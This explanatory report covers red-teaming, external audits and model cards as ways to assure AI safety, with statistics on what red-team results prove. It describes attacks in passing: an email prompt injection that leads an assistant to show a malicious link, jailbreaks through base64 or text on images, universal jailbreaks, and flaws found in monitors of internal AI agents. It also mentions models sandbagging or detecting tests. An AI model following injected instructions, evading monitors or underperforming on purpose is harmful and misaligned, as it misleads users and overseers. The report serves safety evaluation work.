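# Combining red-teaming, external audits and model cards to assure AI safety

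## What are red-teaming, external audits and model cards?

Red-teaming, external audits and model cards are three ways to find faults in an artificial intelligence (AI) system, check its developer's claims and publish what is known about it. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make the system fail or do harm. In an external audit, an outside party checks a developer's safety claims, systems and practices against evidence and stated criteria. A model card is a document in which the developer describes a model's uses, tests, results and limits; a system card also covers the model's safeguards. Researchers are still working out how to combine the three into one framework, and no adopted standard does so yet.

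Red-teaming comes from the military, external audits from accounting, and model cards from machine-learning research. People in AI use all three names loosely, so the terms need careful definitions.

### Red-teaming

The term "red-teaming" comes from war games. In the early nineteenth century the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop simulation in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, when independent evaluators posed as attackers and looked for weaknesses in classified systems.

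AI developers borrowed red-teaming from computer security. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) urged them to run red team exercises, meaning structured efforts to find flaws in a plan, organisation or technical system, often by a dedicated team that thinks and works like an attacker. OpenAI adopted that definition when it tested its language model GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and engaged more than 50, from fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and law. OpenAI kept the label "red team" for simplicity, but conceded in a footnote that it was confusing for this work and that the company was moving to clearer terms, partly to avoid "false assurances".

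*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 104 papers on red-teaming and on jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its safeguards, and found that there was still no agreement on what counts as red-teaming or who should do it. In some papers, people wrote and judged the attacks by hand. In others, a second AI model generated them, a search program altered a prompt until the model failed, or the researchers targeted a particular weak point, such as the training data. The 2023 US executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times, but Feffer and colleagues criticise its definition for leaving open who should take part, with what resources, and how to report the results.

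Majumdar and colleagues complain instead that the practice has become too narrow. Military red teams questioned plans before anyone acted on them and examined people and institutions as well as equipment, whereas AI red teams mostly probe models that already exist. Both complaints can be right, since a field can have many techniques and still apply nearly all of them to existing models.

### External audits

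Auditing is best known in finance, where outside auditors get wide access to a company's internal records, keep the details confidential and report on whether the accounts are sound. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) also trace AI auditing to audits of corporate computer systems, which have had written standards since at least the 1990s, and to industries where mistakes can kill people. US aviation regulators ask airline employees how seriously their employer takes safety. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects drug makers regularly and publishes the results. Auditors in these fields examine how an organisation works as well as what it makes, because inspecting the finished product alone can't show whether it is safe, as Manheim and colleagues argue for medicines and nuclear power.

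The word "audit" has a narrow and a wide use in AI. The narrow use is close to financial auditing. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), an auditor gains access to restricted information and then either testifies that a developer's claims are true or releases the information in anonymised or aggregated form. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed version of this use, written for the companies that build the most capable models. It defines an audit as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". It uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true (such as how much computing power was used to train a model), "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system or the organisation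 that runs it, and "assessment" for any activity that includes either. By these definitions, a researcher who tests a public chatbot without access to non-public information has made an assessment, which may be useful, but not an audit.

In the broad sense of "audit", the same researcher is an auditor. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, published a report on AI accountability in March 2024. One part of it, *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), describes independent audits ranging from "black box" audits, which outsiders conduct without the developer's help, to "white box" audits, which involve substantial access to models and processes. Manheim and colleagues use the word even more broadly, listing the red-teaming of GPT-4 among "safety audit efforts" and calling developers' voluntary checks on themselves "self-audits".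 OpenAI had described the experts' task as probing the model, testing it adversarially and giving feedback, which is much looser than checking a claim against criteria.

Security specialists have resisted merging red-teaming with auditing. Feffer and colleagues cite Wood and Duggan, who wrote that red-teaming "is not an audit". Wood and Duggan's reason was that people who believe they are being audited may share less about possible vulnerabilities, and a red team depends on their candour.

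The dispute over the definition matters because members of the public who read that outside experts "audited" a model will suppose that an independent party looked at the evidence and confirmed something. If the experts spent their time looking for bad outputs, in whatever version of the model the developer gave them, they may have done valuable work without confirming anything. The narrow definition guards against that mistake. But it also requires good access, so an outside check with poor access gets left out of the discussion when it should count as a weak audit.

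This report uses "external audit" as defined at the start, to mean an outside party's check of a developer's safety claims, systems and practices against evidence and stated criteria. The definition doesn't specify how much the auditor could see, so the report states that separately each time. By this definition, the expert testing of GPT-4 was red-teaming by outsiders, not an audit. A company's internal audit is not external even when the company publishes the results, though Brundage and colleagues counted that arrangement in 2020 as one form auditing could take.

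### Model cards and system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019. They proposed that developers release every trained model with a record of one or two pages. They were responding to failures in commercial face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found that commercial systems did not detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The documentation that came with models, if there was any, gave buyers almost no way to see such a problem in advance.

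The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The section on intended use also names uses for which the model is unsuitable, an idea Mitchell and colleagues took from warning labels on food and toys. Their central demand is that developers break test results down by group, such as age or skin type, and by combinations of groups, because a good average can hide bad results for some of the people affected.

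Their two sample cards described a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments, each a single model with one task. That format soon became too narrow for products. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) pointed out that the same kind of image classifier is used differently in a system that flags harmful posts and in one that recommends posts to users, so a card for the classifier cannot describe either product. Meta's first system card covered the ranking of posts in Instagram's feed. For GPT-4, OpenAI drew on both model cards and system cards, and also covered measures outside the model, including use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

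Developers write both kinds of card themselves, and Manheim and colleagues class model cards as self-reporting. Mitchell and colleagues left developers some discretion from the start. They accepted that details of training data might be impossible to provide, and they did not ask companies to reveal proprietary techniques. Developers have used this discretion, so model cards vary in how much they disclose. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* contrasts two from Meta. The card for the language model LLaMA broke the training data down by source, with 67% from a single collection of web text called CCNet, while the card for its successor, LLaMA 2, mentioned only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources".

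### Claims, evidence and threat models

Suppose a manufacturer states that its new family car protects adult passengers in a side collision at 50 kilometres an hour. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues called claims of this kind "verifiable", meaning that they are falsifiable and that evidence and argument can count for or against them. "Our cars are safe" is too vague to qualify. Red-teaming corresponds to a crash test, which yields evidence for or against the claim. An external audit corresponds to a factory inspection, in which an inspector checks whether the cars leaving the line match the one tested, and whether the laboratory recorded every crash or only the ones that went well. A model card corresponds to the owner's manual, with its instructions and warnings. The purpose of all three is assurance, which means giving other people justified confidence that the stated claim is true, through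 evidence they can check.

Every test also assumes a threat model, a statement of who or what could cause which harm, by what route and with what resources. In the car's case, the threat is another vehicle hitting it from the side at a given speed. Mitchell and colleagues recall that testers began to use crash dummies modelled on women's bodies only after serious head injuries in side impacts on the road were found to be more common among women than men. The earlier tests could have been run honestly and still have missed this because their assumptions were too thin. Assumptions also vary a great deal in AI. Feffer and colleagues found that some researchers imagine an adversary who can only type prompts, while others imagine one who can corrupt the training data. A model that withstands malicious prompts may still be defenceless against corrupted training data.

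The last term is configuration, which means the exact model version, safeguards, tools and settings that someone tested or deployed. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 covers two configurations: GPT-4-early, which had minimal safety measures, and GPT-4-launch, which had the additional ones that OpenAI developed before release. The outside experts who red-teamed GPT-4 worked with early versions and with precursors of GPT-4-launch, so the model they attacked was not quite the one the public received. OpenAI reports internal adversarial testing of GPT-4-launch on 10 March 2023. The card excluded image inputs, which OpenAI covered later in its *GPTV System Card* (2023).

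Testing an AI system differs from crash-testing a car in two ways. Human attackers learn from their last attempt and try another angle, while a crash barrier does not adapt. Developers also keep changing an AI system and the software around it after release, whereas a car stays much the same after it is sold. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2026 that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

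### The case for using them together

Each practice supplies something that the others lack. Red-teaming produces findings, but outsiders depend on whoever ran the exercise to report them. Feffer and colleagues looked at six exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found that only three had made public specific examples of the harmful behaviour the testers found. An auditor with access to the unpublished results can ask what the red team had the time and permission to try, whether the developer withheld anything, and whether it fixed the faults. A model card then presents the findings and the auditor's conclusions to people without that access. The card also gives the auditor written claims to check, and an auditor who doubts one can ask for another round of red-teaming.

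Wood and Duggan's point about candour is stronger if a red team's notes go straight to an auditor. Feffer and colleagues warn that red-teaming comes close to "security theater" when developers offer it as an answer to every worry about safety. Combining weak red-teaming with a weak audit and a weak model card could give more false reassurance than any one of them alone.

The idea of combining these practices predates today's chatbots. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues described auditing as a "meta-mechanism" that could assess the quality of other efforts, including red-teaming, and noted that future audits could build on model cards. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues recommended using red-teaming alongside other evaluations, such as audits and algorithmic impact assessments, which are studies of how a system may affect people. They also cited a 2022 paper by Chang and Custis that lists red-teaming,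 audits and model cards as ways to make an AI system more transparent.

NTIA reached a similar position in the same year, after collecting public comments. It favoured a mix of internal and independent evaluations, and thought independent evaluations, "including audits and red-teaming", might be necessary for the riskiest systems. These could verify a developer's claims or measure a system against external benchmarks. Many commenters wanted such accountability measures to be mandatory, while others thought voluntary commitments were enough. NTIA accepted that legal requirements might be needed. It discussed model cards separately, under disclosure.

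These are mostly recommendations to use several tools side by side. They leave much of the design undecided, such as how a red team's finding should change an auditor's conclusion and what information the model card should then give the public. Two questions recur in that design work: what the combination shows about a system's safety that its parts do not show separately, and how anyone could test whether its verdicts are right.

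## What can a red-team result prove?

If red-team testers can repeatedly make a system fail, they have proved that the failure is possible. A null result, where they find no failures, only limits how common failures can be, and only for the kinds of attack they tried. The value of either result depends on choices the organisers make before and during the exercise.

### How an exercise runs

OpenAI and Microsoft have described their red-teaming in some detail. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, explain how OpenAI recruits and directs outside experts. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, report on Microsoft's in-house red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. Since both companies are describing their own work, the accounts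 are better evidence of what the teams did than of how well it worked.

A red-team exercise starts from a threat model. OpenAI's staff usually pick the areas to test, because they have seen the early results, and outside experts then widen or sharpen the list. Microsoft's team starts with a possible harm and works backwards to how an attacker might cause it. In one of its examples, a scammer sends a message with hidden instructions to someone who uses an AI assistant to summarise email. The assistant follows the instructions and displays a malicious link, which the user clicks. The person in a threat model need not be hostile, and Microsoft's testers have also played people in distress who turn to a chatbot for help. A good threat model also saves effort. Large models can often follow instructions written in base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but a small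 model may not be able to decode it, in which case there is little point in attacking it that way.

The organisers then choose testers to suit the threat. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it put more weight on misinformation and bias. The choice of testers limits what an exercise can find, since a tester who cannot tell whether a recipe would work will not know when the model has failed. Microsoft brings in specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons for this reason. Government testers now also take part. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) red-teamed biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI reports that the work exposed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many harmful requests.

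Testers also need a version of the system to attack, and Ahmad and colleagues describe four options. A model without safety measures shows what it can do, but it is awkward to use and behaves differently from the product. A version with partial safety measures shows whether the model refuses harmful requests. A version that adds the surrounding safeguards is closer to the product, but may still lack the monitoring and enforcement that real users face. The released product has all of these protections, but the public is already using it.

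Bullwinkel and colleagues found that crude attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. One model that accepted text and images usually refused typed illegal requests, but often complied when testers wrote malicious instructions on an image. Microsoft also built PyRIT, a free toolkit that generates variations on a prompt, runs attacks automatically and scores the replies. AISI's red team mixes manual and automated attacks, and needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

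A person or a program must then decide which responses count as harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a harmful response. Microsoft's team found that language models were good enough judges of simple matters such as hate speech, but unreliable in specialised fields. Researchers are often vague about what they count as harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. Most of the others adopted a definition from earlier work or left it to the scoring program.

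After a finding is scored, OpenAI's staff have to decide whether it breaks company policy before they fix the problem, and sometimes no policy covers it. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. OpenAI used the red-team data to develop safeguards and a test that detects departures from the approved voice. Developers can also use hand-written attacks to build larger automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write variations on the red team's prompts, then used a classifier to check that the system refused or rewrote requests that went against policy.

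Finally, the testers attack the repaired model again. Microsoft alternated attacks and repairs over several rounds for its Phi-3 language models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair may introduce new risks. By September 2026, OpenAI was checking its new model, GPT-6 Astra, against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and running new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attack programs. If the old jailbreaks no longer work, the repairs have held against those attacks, but finding unknown attacks takes a new search.

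### When the testers find a failure

A failure reported by a red team may not be real. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated exercise that appeared to produce many successful jailbreaks. When people read the responses, they found that most were refusals, which the scoring program had counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that the simple pattern-matching scorers in most red-team software flag about 90% of successful jailbreaks, but also about 30% of harmless replies.

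With those error rates, most of the scorer's flags are wrong when successes are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 attempts succeed. The scorer would flag 90 of them, along with 2,970 of the 9,900 harmless replies, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct. A failure should therefore count as evidence only after someone has read the response, confirmed that it is harmful by a stated criterion, and repeated the attack on the same configuration.

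A confirmed failure refutes any claim that the system never behaves that way, however many other tests the system passes. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testers who have found a harmful response may not know how often the same prompt would produce it, why the prompt worked, or which other prompts would work too. In ordinary software, by contrast, a security hole is usually reproducible and easy to explain.

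Developers also have good reason not to claim that a failure is impossible. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental research that says any output a language model has some chance of producing can be drawn out by a long enough prompt. If so, the practical questions are how often a failure happens and how much effort it takes to cause one.

### When the testers find nothing

The simplest way to interpret a null result is to ask how high the failure rate could be without the testers noticing. Suppose the attempts are independent and each has the same probability p of producing harm. The chance of one clean attempt is then 1 − p, and the chance of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

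If p were high, a long clean run would be very unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so the highest rate still compatible with the result is the one that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. With n = 520, 0.05^(1/520) is about 0.9943, so the bound is 0.57%, or roughly 1 in 174. For large n, the "rule of three" approximates the bound as 3/n, which gives 0.58% here.

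A developer whose model produced no harmful output on 520 independent prompts can say, at 95% confidence, that the harm rate on prompts of that kind is at most 0.57%. This means that if the true rate were above 0.57%, fewer than one such test in 20 would produce no harmful output. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is lower. A rate of 0.57% can still mean many harmful responses. In a million requests of the same kind, for example, it would allow up to 5,700.

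Real tests rarely meet the conditions for even this claim. Test sets often contain many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works through the standard correction. If prompts come in families of 25 and the results within a family have a correlation of just 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 150 independent ones, and the bound would rise to roughly 2%. This is a rough illustration, since the correction is only approximate.

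The scorer can also miss harm. Wan and colleagues compared scoring programs with one researcher's labels and found that a popular classifier from the HarmBench benchmark missed 21 of the 48 responses the researcher had marked as successful attacks. With a scorer that misses that many, zero recorded failures in 520 attempts (again an illustration) would only put an upper bound of about 1% on the true failure rate.

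A clean red-team result on one population of prompts also can't establish a limit on harm in another unless there is some reason to think the model responds similarly to both. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so, as Kaur acknowledges, the comparison can't show how closely the benchmarks resemble what real attackers type.

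### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a result favours "safe" over "unsafe", which an upper bound doesn't measure. The ratio is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is equally likely either way, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind. A ratio of one tenth cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of ten.

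Kaur supposes that an unsafe system has harm rate p and an acceptable one has half that rate, because a 50% reduction is, on Kaur's account, the improvement that safety reports claim most often. The likelihood ratio of n clean prompts is then

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

If p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 520, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 44%, little changed from 50%. If p is 1 in 100, the same 520 clean prompts give a ratio of about 0.07, and the chance drops from 50% to about 7%. The percentages are illustrations, but the ratios follow from Kaur's formula. Clean results become less informative as the harm becomes rarer, because even an unsafe system would usually pass.

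The table gives Kaur's figures for the number of independent prompts, all of them clean, that a tester would need.

| What the clean result achieves | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the system is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
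| Leaves a system with this harm rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

Which row matters depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds that a system is unsafe, and who considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs the hundredfold cut. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty for harms that occur at a rate of 1 in 100 but far too few for those at 1 in 10,000.

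Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift belief within a given budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds once the harm rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. Nobody has good measurements of how often models help with biological or chemical weapons, so Kaur does not claim that the rate is that low. If it is, a bigger test set won't solve the problem, and developers will need another kind of evidence.

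The paper also says that finding no failures can be stronger evidence than finding one when harm is common enough. The arithmetic is right, but the statement is easy to misread because it concerns how often the system fails, not whether it can fail at all. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, an unsafe system should fail about five times in 520 attempts and an acceptable one between two and three times. A single failure is fewer than expected from either system, so it also counts in the system's favour. One reproduced failure still proves that the system can fail, while finding none is almost no evidence that it can't, as Kaur also notes.

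This analysis is a July 2026 preprint by a single author at the research lab of APIsec, a security company. Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary, which makes it easy to check, and traces the underlying bound to a 1983 medical statistics paper. The choice of "half the rate" for an acceptable system has a limited effect, because even comparing the unsafe system with a perfectly harmless one would only cut the sample sizes by about half. The harm rates are weaker inputs because they are assumptions.

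There may be a partial way round the limit, because Kaur's calculation applies to tests that record only whether each response was harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, measures the probability that a given prompt produces harm, even when the sampled response is a refusal. A jailbreak that seems to fail may still work once in several thousand tries. The method takes the ten highest probabilities in a small test, fits a line to how they grow with the number of prompts, and extends that line to the number of prompts expected after release.

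They tried this on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The forecasts are useful, but they assume that the prompts after release resemble those in the test and that attackers don't adapt. They help with rare harms that a test missed because its sample was small, but not with attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

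Finding examples of rare behaviour still takes a long time. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested methods for training a program to produce realistic examples of a chosen unwanted behaviour. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, in which researchers sample from the model until they have collected some examples and then train the program on those. The sampling takes longer when the behaviour is rarer.

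### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

A skilled human red team adapts its prompts to the model's responses rather than working through a fixed list. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, even if it contains 100 prompts. Entering 100 into the formulas above would make a null result look far stronger than it is. A second trial requires a different tester to start again without the first tester's notes.

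One trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. A failure to break the model is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence if the harm rate were 1 in 1,000.

Suppose instead that the campaign breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 85% of the time. Its attack success rate against unsafe models is as high as before, but a null result now has a ratio of only two thirds. Null results from five independent campaigns would together be slightly weaker evidence than one null result in the previous example. If both rates were 90%, a null result would provide no evidence. Kaur made up these percentages to show how the formula behaves, but in general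 the strength of the evidence depends on the gap between the two rates, which testers call discrimination. A high attack success rate alone doesn't show how large that gap is.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team, reports a 100% success rate across all the systems tested, but the time needed for a jailbreak had grown from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. A campaign with no time limit would break both models and couldn't distinguish them, whereas a one-hour limit might reveal the difference. Recording effort therefore gives a red team information that the success rate alone would hide, though the developer still has to explain why a seven-hour delay is long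 enough for the threat in question.

Testers can't judge a null result without knowing how often their procedure finds a dangerous capability that is present. They can measure this by running the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and counting how often they get it to show that capability (elicitation). If they succeed nine times in ten, failing with a new model is informative, but if they succeed only twice in ten, the new model may well have the capability too. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report this rate.

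The control has to resemble the new model closely enough for its result to carry over, and it may not if the new model detects that it is being tested. Testers also need to know how often the procedure appears to succeed on an acceptable model. This rate is harder to measure because someone first has to establish that the model is acceptable. As a fallback, Kaur uses the highest plausible rate, which errs on the side of caution. Small samples also leave uncertainty that no formula can remove. For example, nine successes in ten campaigns give a standard 95% interval for the true rate of about 55% to nearly 100%, and ten independent expert campaigns are already expensive.

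### Comparing attack success rates

Developers and researchers often use attack success rates to rank models or to show that a new version is safer than the old one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these comparisons are invalid. For a comparison to be valid, they say, the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each rate must measure its quantity properly.

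Their main example comes from a study of two ways of attacking Meta's Llama 2 model. The study's own method, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and it scored 0.89. GCG, which adds a string of optimised characters to the prompt, scored 0.31. But for Generation Exploitation, the researchers sampled 392 responses per harmful request, kept the most promising one, and counted the request as a success if that response was harmful. For GCG, they sampled only one. The extra tries make a large difference, because a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

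Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by giving a smaller Llama 2 model 160 requests from another study, 50 times each. They used no jailbreak, but increased the randomness of the model's responses. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. In the study that supplied the requests, most of the specialised jailbreaks had success rates below 60% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that some sophisticated attacks owe much of their success to the number of tries.

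Scoring errors can also make equally vulnerable systems appear different. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge scores about 80% of each system's responses correctly. If the judge tends towards false alarms on one system and misses on the other, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

Wan and colleagues found something similar in real data. They ran eight scoring programs that researchers use on the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama 3 look more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). The human labels showed almost no difference between the models. The programs disagreed partly because the HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's fake news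 stories and reviews, while the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. One researcher supplied all the human labels, so they aren't a perfect standard, and the HarmBench gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, a researcher who used only one program could have reported either model as more vulnerable, depending on the program.

The same questions apply to figures that developers publish. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is large, and using the same tests for both models avoids the most basic flaw in such a comparison. A reader would still want to know how many attempts each request received, whether the scorer made similar errors on both models, and whether OpenAI had trained Astra on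 jailbreaks like those in the tests.

### Discovery or certification?

Many practitioners would say that this analysis misjudges the purpose of red-teaming, which is to find surprises. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming from safety benchmarking because benchmarks measure harms that people already recognise, whereas a red team can discover a new kind of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their criticism for the same reason. If a tester finds a dangerous behaviour that nobody expected, the exercise was worthwhile, even without a random sample or positive control.

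The objection is right about how to run an exploratory exercise. Forcing every tester to repeat a fixed script would make the results easier to count but might well prevent the best discoveries. The objection doesn't help a developer who cites the exercise as evidence that the system is safe, though. The developer can say that experts looked for problems and that the ones they found were fixed. To claim that the remaining risk is low, the developer also needs evidence of how likely the experts were to find any problems that remained.

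One programme can serve both purposes if the developer keeps their results separate. Exploration supplies failures and new threat models. Once the testers know what to look for, they can design a separate test with a fixed scoring rule, a known number of independent trials and a positive control. That test should use new prompts, because after a developer has repaired a system against a set of attacks, a clean run on that set mainly confirms the repair and provides little evidence about future attacks.

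A null result also depends on the skill of the attackers at the time. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a developer's red team had found no universal jailbreak a month earlier, that result would have applied only to the older techniques. Changes to the system can also make a result out of date. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) recommends repeating red-teaming after structural changes to an application, and cautions that the attack success rate may differ between sessions even when the application hasn't changed.

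In a safety argument, a reproduced failure is evidence against a specific claim about a specific configuration, and the developer has to repair the fault, narrow the claim or explain why the failure is tolerable. If testing finds no failure, the result gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The argument has to state that bound along with the date, the threat model, the number of independent trials, the scoring rule and how often the procedure detects a known flaw (a positive control). Most of these details are in the developer's own records, so outside readers need someone with access to confirm them.

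## What can an external audit add?

An external auditor with access to a developer's records can check things that a red team usually has to take for granted. Red-teamers test the system the developer gives them, and rarely know whether customers will use the same system, whether earlier testers found worse faults, or what the company does with models it doesn't release. An auditor may be able to find out, depending on how much the company reveals, but may not be free to report all of it.

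### What an auditor can check

A test result applies only to the configuration tested, and customers may be using a different one. Without changing the model itself, a developer can change its standing instructions (the system prompt), its filters, its tools, or the rules that decide which of several models answers a request. Any of these changes can make the product more dangerous. The system can also change during a test. Brundage and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some providers have switched evaluators to weaker models at busy times without telling them.

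An auditor can check whether the tested model matches the public product by comparing the statistical patterns of their answers. This may reveal changes to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. But researchers don't yet know the limits of the technique, and have hardly studied whether it would reveal a new system prompt or filter. To detect those, the auditor needs the company's configuration records. The problem of mismatched versions already arose with GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* recalls that ARC, the organisation from which the evaluation nonprofit METR grew, concluded that it would have to test the final version, and train it further itself, before anyone could reliably judge the model's riskier abilities.

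Outsiders also can't detect selective reporting from published results. A developer could run twenty tests and publish only the best fifteen without stating anything false. An auditor can ask for the log of every run, repeat a sample of the tests and check whether the results match the published figures. With the same access, an auditor could find out, for example, how many attempts each request received in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor. An auditor could also try the red team's procedure on a positive control.

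Several large developers have published safety policies, and an auditor can check whether they follow them. The evidence includes release checklists, decision records and staff messages raising concerns. Documents describe how a process should work, so auditors also need to ask employees how it works in practice. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

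However, a company can fully comply with a lax policy. Brundage and colleagues complain that developers often set the threshold for unacceptable risk very high and describe their safeguards vaguely. They therefore want auditors to judge companies against laws and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies, though they concede that no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria yet exists.

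Some of the most serious risks may lie outside the product. Developers use models internally, sometimes with fewer restrictions and broader permissions than customers get, and a red team that tests only the public chatbot will not examine that use. A company with a well-guarded product may also secure its model weights poorly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the surrounding safeguards, which makes a good red-team result for those safeguards irrelevant. At least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. With enough access, outsiders can find weaknesses in internal systems as well. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

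### How much the auditor can see

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit requires. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that the minimum should be black-box access, in which the auditor sees only the system's outputs. This access yields concrete evidence about a specific system, works for any kind of model, and carries less risk for the developer than deeper access. The paper also claims that the results are bound to match how the system behaves in practice, but that holds only if the auditor queries the system that customers use.

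Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than black-box access. The two positions are compatible, since one concerns the least an auditor can work with and the other what a rigorous audit takes. This table shows which claims each level of access lets an auditor check. The definitions come from Brundage and colleagues, while the claims are illustrations.

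| Access level | What the auditor can see or use | Example of a claim the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (outputs only) | Answers to the auditor's own prompts | "The system refuses requests of this kind at least 99% of the time" |
| Outside-the-box (documents and other resources) | Training data, source code, logs, internal records, versions without safeguards | "We reported every test result and followed our release policy" |
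| Grey-box (partial internal access) | Written reasoning, probabilities of possible outputs, some internal activity | "The model did not underperform on purpose in our tests" |
| White-box (full access) | Weights, architecture and all internal activity | "The model's internal workings support our explanation of its behaviour" |

Grey-box access includes everything in black-box access, and white-box access includes both. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor could have a model's weights and still know nothing about how the company decided to release it.

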